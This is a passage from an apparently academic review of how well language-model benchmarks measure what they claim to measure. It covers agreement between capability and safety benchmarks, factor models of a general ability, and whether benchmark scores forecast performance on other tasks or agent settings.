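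For the remaining 48 benchmarks, they computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of model rankings and averaged the correlations within and between labels. For the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, they also made a finer comparison with the Rasch model, which predicts whether an answer is right from the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty. For each pair of these benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and fitted two versions of the Rasch model to the rest. One version gives each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. They compared the two versions' predictions of the hidden answers by AUC, the probability that a version assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The gain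 from separate abilities is the increase in AUC over the single-ability version. A gain near zero means that one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

### Agreement within and between labels

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability labels than for safety labels. Many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks had correlations around zero or below. The same pattern appeared in the item-level comparison, where using separate abilities for benchmarks with the same label improved prediction by 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety.

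However, with summarisation left out, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly on average as those with the same label (a difference of 0.00). The next table gives the gain in prediction from separate abilities for some of the pairs.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
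| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ slightly more from each other than from knowledge benchmarks. So when a developer cites a model's high rank on a reasoning benchmark, a knowledge benchmark would often have given the model a similar rank.

Scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks can correlate strongly even if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in language models, because developers usually improve both together by building larger models and training them longer. Similarly, if each pupil in a school had studied French for as long as German, scores in the two languages would correlate strongly even though the languages are different. To separate the two abilities, researchers would need models that know a great deal but reason badly, or the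 reverse, just as an examiner would need pupils who had studied only one of the languages.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks did measure different things. Their average correlation was −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. In the extreme case, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusal and zero for over-refusal. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to detect such excessive caution, and the negative correlation suggests that they succeeded.

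The gain of 0.062 for these pairs is harder to interpret. In the Rasch model, a single ability can only raise scores on both benchmarks or lower both. Desai and colleagues therefore reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, which correlated negatively with capability, but they don't report reversing over-refusal scores. A general readiness to refuse might explain much of both scores by raising one and lowering the other. Even so, a buyer needs both scores, because a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

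Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate slightly more with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks that had other safety labels. The difference in absolute correlation averaged 0.04 across the four groups.

Safety benchmarks can agree weakly even when they are well built. Desai and colleagues compare the concepts these benchmarks measure to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, including heartbeat and breathing. The five signs needn't correlate for the total to be useful. Privacy may be similar. One privacy benchmark tests whether a model reveals email addresses from its training data, and another compares its judgments about sensitive information with people's. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other, although both test aspects of privacy. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the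 trait would not be a single thing. A developer who reports only one of these benchmarks and calls the result "privacy" would still be claiming more than the benchmark measures.

Noise could also explain some of the weak agreement, because unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Desai and colleagues checked their rankings against HELM's, but the two projects had only three models in common, too few to estimate how reliable each benchmark is. Some of their samples were also small. They used 30 items from MATH, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

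The main results don't depend on older models. Desai and colleagues found that the gap in agreement between capability and safety labels was 0.38 for the 26 models released from October 2024 onwards and 0.21 for the 27 earlier ones. The results also held when a different language model judged the answers on four of the benchmarks.

### Shared format and shared concept

Campbell and Fiske's concern about method also applies to benchmarks, since two benchmarks may agree because they use the same answer format. Desai and colleagues paired up the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and ran a regression with each pair as one observation, to estimate how strongly a shared label and a shared scoring format were each associated with a higher correlation.

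| How they grouped the formats | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free answer with exact match, free answer with a model as judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model as judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, sharing a format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as sharing a label. With only two formats, sharing a label did not help predict similarity.

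The size of this effect is uncertain because format and label largely coincide in these data. All the benchmarks in this comparison that used a model as judge were refusal benchmarks, and the only refusal benchmark without a judge was a multiple-choice part of SG-Bench. The second row of the table therefore depends heavily on SG-Bench, whose rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than of other refusal tests. Format may not be the only reason, since choosing the safer of two options is a different behaviour from refusing a request. Campbell and Fiske's design would also require model-judged reasoning tests and more multiple-choice refusal tests.

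The evidence from bias benchmarks is better, because several of them give separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, the gender score from one benchmark should agree most with the gender scores from others. Instead, the race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed far more. Their average correlation was 0.72 higher, a very large difference on a scale from −1 to 1. This could be because benchmarks differ in what their builders count as bias or in their answer format, and the result doesn't show which matters more. Either way, a "gender bias" score describes a model's behaviour on that benchmark much better than it describes gender bias in general.

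### Two bias benchmarks that may measure something else

Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks fit another label better than their own. For each benchmark, they averaged the absolute values of its correlations with the benchmarks under the other label, then subtracted the same average for its own label. A positive result suggests that the benchmark fits the other label better.

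BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, was 0.15 closer to reasoning than to bias (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), possibly because its items also test careful reading. In one item, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be careless about what follows from a text. If a new model gets more such items right, it may have become less biased or better at reading.

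Developers nevertheless use BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ also has a bias score, which developers report less often.

The fairness part of DecodingTrust correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with bias tests, by 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24). This benchmark gives a model a description of a person, including race, gender, age and education, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score gets worse as the rate of positive answers differs more between groups. A model that knows more about existing inequality may therefore do worse, and the benchmark does correlate negatively with knowledge tests. Whether this makes the benchmark invalid depends on what its users mean by fairness. Someone who thinks a model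 should never use race to guess income would say the benchmark has detected a real fault, even if the fault comes from accurate knowledge.

The procedure leaves some labels unchanged. For example, the over-refusal part of OR-Bench was at least 0.52 closer to its own label than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

### Factor models and the general factor

Forty-eight benchmarks have 1,128 pairwise correlations between them, too many to interpret one at a time. A factor model tries to explain them with a few unobserved abilities. In the simplest version, the score of model $j$ on benchmark $i$ is

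$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i f_j + e_{ij}$$

where $f_j$ is the model's ability, the loading $\lambda_i$ says how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and the error $e_{ij}$ contains everything peculiar to the benchmark as well as noise. If all scores and abilities have a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, it is 0.72.

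Researchers can specify the abilities in different ways. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares several possibilities, including a separate and unrelated ability for each benchmark, which it describes as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, and one general ability behind all of them. A bifactor model combines a general ability $g$ with a specific ability $s$ for each group of benchmarks:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i g_j + \mu_i s_j + e_{ij}$$

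Suppose two reasoning benchmarks both have a general loading of 0.8 and a specific reasoning loading of 0.4. They correlate $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.80$. A knowledge benchmark with the same general loading correlates 0.64 with each of them. Most of the agreement between the reasoning benchmarks therefore has nothing to do with reasoning in particular. If a researcher removes the general ability statistically, the two reasoning benchmarks still correlate

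$$\frac{0.80 - 0.64}{1 - 0.64} \approx 0.44$$

while the correlation between reasoning and knowledge falls to zero. Desai and colleagues did not make such a correction and suggest it for future work, so a modest difference between reasoning and knowledge could still be hidden in their data.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to find such factors in language models. It analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM and found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Desai and colleagues examined BBQ because it loaded highly on the reasoning factor. But the 2023 sample was small, and the factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. According to Kearns, the comprehension factor also correlated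 at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so it may have reflected size more than comprehension.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed 591 language models from a public leaderboard, starting with abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. They couldn't get a statistical model with those separate abilities to fit. A model with one general factor and one narrower factor for reading and subject knowledge fit acceptably, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They named the general factor "artificial general ability" but left open whether it resembles intelligence or acquired expertise.

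Later studies found the same pattern in other data. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70%, although a statistical test supported keeping up to three factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations between all the benchmarks it compares, but HumanEval, a programming test, correlates at only 0.04 with a harder version of MMLU. This low correlation is weak evidence that the two tests measure separate abilities, because the paper accepts correlations from as few as five models.

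Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined capability benchmarks into a single score and correlated it with safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. The correlation was high, for example, for truthfulness and for resistance to a fixed set of misleading inputs. It was fairly low for bias and for resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. It was negative for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and for the risk that a model helps with weapons. A developer who simply trains a larger model could therefore report better scores on many safety benchmarks and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

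A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A truthfulness score, for example, should rise with knowledge, because a model has to know the facts to state them correctly. But such a score gives little information about whether a model says what it believes.

The general factor in language models has the same problem as the test of mechanical and electrical facts. If children aged 5 to 15 took the same tests of spelling, arithmetic and ball-throwing, all the scores would correlate, because older children do better at all three. This would not show that one ability underlies spelling and throwing. In a sample of language models, size and amount of training may have the same effect as age. Cronbach and Meehl mention that psychologists at first chose items for intelligence tests partly because older children did better on them, but say that an item that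 correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect.

### Separating ability from model size

Kearns tried to account for size directly. He took the results of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, answering questions about a table of penguins and tracking objects that people swap.

The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It ranged from 0.11, between a task about sport and one about who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed things. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict scores from the number of parameters, and correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average fell to 0.48, so model size accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but a good deal remains.

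His main proposal, the structured capabilities model, lets each ability depend on size. If $n_j$ is the number of parameters in model $j$, the abilities are

$$f_j = w \log n_j + u_j$$

where $w$ gives the effect of size on each ability and $u_j$ is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one that starts at the level of guessing, which is 50% on a task with two options. The next table compares two S-shaped models, each with five factors.

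| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA, a measure of misfit (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC, which weighs fit against complexity (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Shared variance that the three largest factors explain | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Both models fit well by the usual standards. The model without size fits slightly better on the first two measures, but the model with size has a clearly better AIC. AIC includes a penalty of 2 points for each extra quantity a model has to estimate. Adding size increases the penalty by 10 points but improves the total by 3,295.

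Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but changing the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. In a straight-line model without size, a single factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In his own model, which is S-shaped and includes size, no factor explains more than 41%. The S-shaped model without size has almost the same three factors, as the last row of the table shows. Size also explained only 47% of the dominant factor's variation. The three smaller factors may themselves correlate, in which case a general ability could still lie behind them.

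Kearns may also have underestimated the effect of scale, because he measured it by the number of parameters, and a small model with more training can outperform a larger one with less. A measure that included training might explain more of the remaining correlation of 0.48. His results show that part of the general factor reflects model size, but they don't establish what the rest reflects.

Kearns interprets the three factors as different abilities. One is mostly simple counting and parsing, another is a feeling for meaning, as in detecting sarcasm, and the third is keeping track of several steps. The factors also appear at different model sizes, with the third found mostly in the largest models, so they may reflect how hard the tasks are as much as what kind of ability they require. When Kearns used his factors to predict scores on tasks he had left out, the average error was lower than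 with an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$).

The data can't be used to separate the effect of the trait from that of the method either, since all 19 tasks are multiple choice and come from the same benchmark. The 4,395 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because many models on this leaderboard are versions of the same few pre-trained ones.

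### Putting limits on the valid share of a score

Factor analysis requires results from many models on many benchmarks, but Cronbach and Meehl's method for estimating how much of a score reflects the intended construct requires only two correlations. In their example, a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem, which puts that share between 36% and 84%.

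To see where these limits come from, divide the reliable part of the test score into unrelated parts:

$$T = cC + kK + r$$

Here $C$ is creativity, $K$ is arithmetic knowledge and $r$ is everything else. If $T$, $C$ and $K$ each have a variance of 1, the share of the variance in $T$ that reflects creativity is $c^2$. The correlation with knowledge is $k = 0.40$, so knowledge accounts for $k^2 = 0.16$ of the variance and creativity can account for at most 0.84.

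The lower limit assumes that the laboratory problem and the test have only creativity in common. If $q$ is the laboratory problem's correlation with creativity, its correlation with the test is $cq = 0.60$. Since $q$ can't be greater than 1, $c$ must be at least 0.60 and $c^2$ at least 0.36. Better information about the laboratory problem would narrow the range. For example, if $q$ were known to be 0.80, $c$ would be 0.75 and $c^2$ would be about 0.56.

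Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that the lower limit is less secure than the upper one, because the laboratory problem may share something irrelevant with the test. Suppose the laboratory problem also correlates 0.50 with arithmetic knowledge. Knowledge then contributes $0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.20$ to the correlation of 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for creativity. Knowledge also accounts for a quarter of the variance in the laboratory problem, so $q^2$ can be at most 0.75. The lower limit becomes $0.40^2 / 0.75$, or about 21%.

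The same calculation works for a benchmark. Suppose a bias benchmark correlates 0.80 with a reasoning test and 0.30 with how unequally models treat job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If bias is by definition independent of reasoning, at most 36% of the benchmark's reliable variance reflects bias. At least 9% does, provided that the benchmark and the unequal treatment have only bias in common. A developer who cited this benchmark as evidence about bias would be relying on scores that differ mostly for other reasons.

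The upper limit holds only if the two abilities are independent. If a reasoning benchmark correlates 0.80 with a knowledge test, a researcher can't conclude that 64% of the variance in the benchmark's scores is irrelevant to reasoning, because theories of ability generally predict that reasoning and knowledge correlate. Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to state which correlations they expect before they look at the scores.

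## Whether scores forecast performance on other tasks

People who choose a model by its benchmark score usually want to use it for a different task. To find out whether the score forecasts success on that task, a researcher tests the same models on both and computes the correlation. The task serves as the criterion, and the correlation can be no more trustworthy than that criterion.

### When the criterion is no better than the test

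Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who called a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They suppose that four tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate positively. By custom, the ratings are the criterion and the tests are the predictors, but a correlation is the same in both directions. The evidence shows only that all five measures reflect some common factor. Treating the psychiatrist as the authority would be justified only if someone had already shown that his theory and methods were excellent.

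A test can start from a poor criterion and become more trusted than that criterion. People came to trust the thermometer over touch, and Binet's intelligence scale over teachers' judgments. The thermometer earned that trust because different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and gas pressure varied almost linearly with the readings. Binet's scale still had to agree with teachers' judgments at first, and psychologists dropped reaction time as a measure of ability because it didn't agree with them. If a benchmark disagrees with its criterion, its builder could likewise trust the benchmark, but would first need comparable evidence that it is the better measure.

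A common shortcut is to show that a new test agrees with an established one and then to borrow the established test's record of prediction. Cronbach and Meehl accept this only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any reliable variance of its own. Suppose a new benchmark $x$ correlates $r_{xy}$ with an established benchmark $y$, which correlates $r_{yz}$ with a task $z$. The correlation between the new benchmark and the task can then lie anywhere in the range

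$$r_{xy}r_{yz} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

If a new benchmark correlates at 0.90 with an old one, and the old one correlates at 0.60 with a task, the new benchmark's correlation with the task could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. The new benchmark could predict performance on the task much better than the old one or be almost useless, so researchers have to test it against the task directly.

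### Commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran such a test on four popular common-sense benchmarks. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to. The other three test whether it can predict how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag), how people will react (Social IQA), and how objects behave (Physical IQA). Other researchers had published a repaired version of each benchmark. Two of these versions leave out bad items (GoldenSwag keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000), and the other two reword the items.

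Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models from six families on all eight versions and on eight other tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge. They took the option with the highest average probability as the model's answer. They scored most tasks by both accuracy and macro-F1, which weights every answer category equally. The last column of the table shows which correlations with the commonsense benchmarks were statistically significant.

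| Task | Items (approx.) | What the model has to work out | Significant correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a character wrongly believes | Positive |
| TRIP | 100 | How a series of actions changes physical objects | Positive |
| SARC7 | 100 | What kind of sarcasm a speaker is using | Positive, mainly for accuracy |
| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker implies | Several negative, for macro-F1 |
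| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | None positive |
| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | None positive |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time expression fits a dialogue | None positive |
| CEI | 31 | How a speaker feels | None positive |

Models' rankings on commonsense benchmarks poorly predicted their rankings on the tasks. A model's rank differed by about six places on average between a benchmark and a task, compared with 7.7 places expected among 23 models if the task ranking were random. The three best models on a benchmark were seldom the three best on a task, so a buyer who picked the top commonsense model would usually have missed the best model for the task.

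Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better at predicting performance on the tasks. Three of the repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals did, and for most pairs Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable difference in how well the two versions predicted the tasks. The clearest difference favoured an original, WinoGrande, which correlated 0.883 with False Beliefs, while its reworded version, WinoWhat, correlated only 0.351. Removing bad items can make a score more accurate without making it a better predictor, because a fault that lowers every model's score by about the same amount doesn't change their order.

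The WinoGrande result also illustrates the criterion problem. Rewording may have damaged a good test. Or it may have removed an irrelevant advantage, such as familiarity with much-copied text, that helped the same models on both WinoGrande and False Beliefs. In that case, the reworded test would be the better one despite its lower correlation. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

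### What a commonsense score adds

A benchmark score may correlate highly with performance on a task mainly because both reflect the general factor behind most benchmark scores. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for what a score adds to a prediction beyond what the user already knows. A personnel test that predicts job performance has no incremental validity for an employer who already has the applicants' school grades if adding the test score doesn't improve the prediction.

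One way to check is a partial correlation, which removes the share of the agreement that a third variable $z$ explains:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If a benchmark and a task correlate 0.70, and each correlates 0.80 with model size, removing the effect of size leaves a partial correlation of only 0.17. Gevers and Daelemans removed the effects of size, model family and scores on three control tests (grammar, science, and mathematics and logic). They also corrected for the number of comparisons. Eight benchmark versions and eight tasks give 64 correlations, of which about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance. After both corrections, no correlation remained significant.

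That is weak evidence that commonsense scores add nothing. Accounting for six model families, model size and the control scores uses up much of the information in a sample of 23 models. Some of the remaining correlations were also large, especially between HellaSwag and TRIP.

A second check asks whether the scores improve predictions for models from a family the researcher has never seen. Gevers and Daelemans set aside all the Llama models, for example, fitted a regression to the other five families, and predicted how each Llama model would do on a task. They repeated this for every family. Leaving out a single model would be an easier test, because its close relatives would still be in the data. They measured success by

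$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a model's actual result, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average result. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0. Worse ones give a negative value.

Size and control scores predicted accuracy on TRIP with an $R^2$ of 0.04, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.45. For False Beliefs, $R^2$ rose from −0.28 to 0.48. That increase of 0.77 partly reflects how poorly the controls predicted, so the final value is a better measure of how useful the forecast is. $R^2$ was also positive for Presupposition, but lower (0.24 for accuracy and 0.08 for macro-F1). Results for Implicature and Indirect Requests depended on the scoring measure. TimeDial improved on accuracy, the only measure that applies to it. For CEI and SARC7, the predictions were worse than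 predicting the average.

The two checks can both be right, because the partial correlations remove all differences between families, while a forecast for a new family depends partly on those differences. Commonsense scores may therefore help predict how a new family compares with the others but do little to help predict which of its members is best.

The benchmarks' labels did not reliably indicate which tasks their scores would predict. If Social IQA measures social common sense in particular, it should predict tasks about emotions and beliefs better than tasks about physical events. But across all the benchmarks and tasks, scores correlated less when the benchmark and task matched in subject than when they didn't. Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that the False Beliefs and TRIP tasks are easier to predict because they work similarly to the benchmarks.

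The study tested 23 models from six families, and models in the same family are not fully independent, so the effective sample size is somewhere between six and 23. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models. Some of the criteria are also noisy. CEI has 31 items, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and such a measure would correlate weakly even with a perfect predictor. All eight criteria are themselves tests, scored in the same way as the benchmarks. The study can therefore show that commonsense scores fail to predict performance on similar tests, but even a high correlation would not have shown that they predict performance in conversations with people.

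### Forecasting one benchmark from five others

Forecasts look much better for leading models and popular benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the possible combinations. They found that two numbers per model are enough to reproduce most of the scores. If $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, written as a fraction, their method is in essence

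$$\ln\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}} \approx u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where the two values of $u$ describe the model and the two values of $v$ describe the benchmark. A few known scores are enough to estimate a new model's $u$ values, which then give predictions for all the other benchmarks.

The most demanding test used 27 newly released models. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the method only to data from before the model's release, then gave the method five of the model's scores. The median error in predicting the other scores was 4.8 points. Whether that is accurate enough to be useful depends on how much scores vary on the benchmark. If the leading models all score between 85% and 90%, a guess of 87.5% for each of them would never be off by more than 2.5 points.

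This result is compatible with Gevers and Daelemans's. Published scores come mostly from tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and tool use, skills that developers work to improve together. Inferring what a speaker implies is a less common target. If two numbers are enough to forecast a model's scores, further benchmarks can have little incremental validity. For example, if GPQA and four other benchmarks predict a programming score well, adding that score to those five improves a forecast little. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't conclude that such benchmarks are unnecessary, because running one can still show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data.

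### Whether an agent's rank carries over

The evidence for agents is more limited. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging leaderboards by how well an agent's rank carries over to new settings. They call this predictive validity, but in 1955 the term required an outside criterion, and their tests all use one family of industrial maintenance benchmarks.

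Their main evidence comes from a competition in which teams built agents for tasks such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. All teams had to use the same language model, and could change only how the agent planned its work (in the planning track) or carried out a given plan (in the execution track). A public leaderboard scored their attempts on 11 scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about other kinds of equipment.

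| Track | Entries | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 (0.35 to 0.87) |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 (−0.64 to 0.45) |

The interval for the correlation includes a moderate positive value, so it is too wide to support the organisers' conclusion that public execution scores contain no information about hidden performance. Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. Chance alone could also produce much of the change in rankings. The leader in the execution track fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, or from 8 to 5 of 11 scenarios. If an agent's underlying success rate stayed the same, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 21 points, so a 27-point fall is unremarkable.

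The planning scores probably fell partly because a team's best public attempt is likely to be a lucky one, and the luck doesn't carry over. Every entry used the same language model, so the entries may also have been more alike than those on an ordinary leaderboard, and similar entries are harder to rank consistently.

Patel and colleagues cite two further findings. In an earlier comparison of agents on six benchmarks, rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In a maintenance benchmark, the success rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors. The second finding is weak evidence about ranks, because scores can fall sharply while the order of the models stays the same, as in the ImageNet rebuild.

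The rest is a plan. Patel and colleagues want to test rankings under three increasingly severe changes:

- **Held-out scenarios.** Rank the agents on part of a benchmark and check the order on the rest.
- **A new subject.** Rank them on five kinds of equipment or task and check the order on a sixth.
- **Altered wording.** Rephrase the requests, rename the machines, shift the dates or add irrelevant details.

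They will consider their position well supported only if the rank correlation is below 0.85 under at least two of these changes and other conditions are met. They have planned a pilot study and specified what they would do after each result, but they have not run it. For example, they will weaken their central claim if the pilot correlation exceeds 0.95 for all three kinds of agent.

Noise alone can push a correlation below the 0.85 threshold. The pilot therefore needs an estimate of how closely repeated rankings match when only chance differs between them.

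They also propose a score for each agent $c$:

$$PV(c) = \alpha \bar{Y}_c - \beta \sigma_c - \gamma\, \mathrm{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average result, $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation of its rank across the changed settings, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ the spread of its results across scenarios. The weights are not yet fixed, and the units matter as much as the weights. Suppose agent A averages 80% and ranks 1st, 5th and 9th in three settings, so that $\sigma = 4$, while agent B averages 76% and always ranks 3rd. With weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, A wins by 63.2 to 60.8. If the averages are written as 0.80 and 0.76, B wins by 0.61 to −0.16. In the competition, one part of the final score was mistakenly on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others were on a scale from 0 to 100, and correcting this would have swapped the top two teams.

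### Predicting success from what an item demands

An average score doesn't show which items a model will get right, so it is a poor guide to performance on new tasks. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH, although the developers of both benchmarks present them as tests of mathematical reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such differences by rating what each item requires.

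The 18 scales each run from 0 (not needed) to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means about a tenth as many people could solve the item. For example, a question about where a girl will look for her marble after someone has moved it without her knowing might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

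GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers on a sample of 50 items per scale. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate the model's chance of success on an item from the item's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

They measured the predictions by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect separation of successes from failures and 0.5 for a predictor that gives every item the model's average score. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026 reports these results, averaged over the models with more weight on the better ones:

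| Items to predict | AUC from demand ratings | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 4 points |

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but fell further behind as the items became less familiar, which suggests that it had learned quirks of particular benchmarks.

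These forecasts are good, especially for benchmarks the predictor was not trained on, but they are weakest where a user is most likely to need them. In the preprint, the drop in AUC from familiar items to new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. That shortage has probably worsened, because leading models have since become much stronger. Some of the 0.84 on familiar tasks may also come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on a test of date arithmetic and 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark, so a predictor that could only tell these two apart would rank many items correctly.

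Microsoft's web article *ADeLe* says that the ADeLe method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the AUC of 0.882 for predicting GPT-4o's success, which is not an accuracy and comes from new items on familiar tasks. On tasks left out of training, the AUC was 0.852. Accuracy and AUC can differ greatly. GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the items correctly, so a predictor that always forecasts success would have an accuracy of 71.3% and an AUC of 0.5.

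Two other studies tested related methods, though not these ratings. *Beyond the high score* (2025) used the demands of each test situation to predict the results of submitted AI agents that interact with others. The predictions beat a simple average for most submissions, but for several they were poor. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, worked with four programming benchmarks. They extended the Rasch model, which predicts success from ability and difficulty, by splitting an agent's ability into a part for its language model $m$ and a part for its scaffold $s$, the software that lets the model use tools:

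$$P(\text{success on task } j) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

One method estimates the difficulty $\beta_j$ of a new task from its description, the existing code, the official solution and the tests. On all four benchmarks, these estimates predicted success on new tasks better than an agent's average success rate did. Benchmark builders can use the method to choose tasks of suitable difficulty without paying for full runs, which cost about $350 to $500 per agent on SWE-bench Verified. The method is less useful to a programmer with an unsolved problem, because the official solution doesn't exist yet.

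### Human votes as the criterion

All these studies predict results on tests. Some researchers instead compare benchmark scores with results from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues, who built a benchmark called MixEval from existing test items that resemble questions people type on the web. MixEval scores had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena results.

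Votes have some advantages as a criterion. They don't require an answer key, and voters choose the questions, so the questions aren't limited to tasks a benchmark builder considers typical. For a company that mainly wants people to like its chatbot's replies, votes also come close to directly measuring the outcome it wants.

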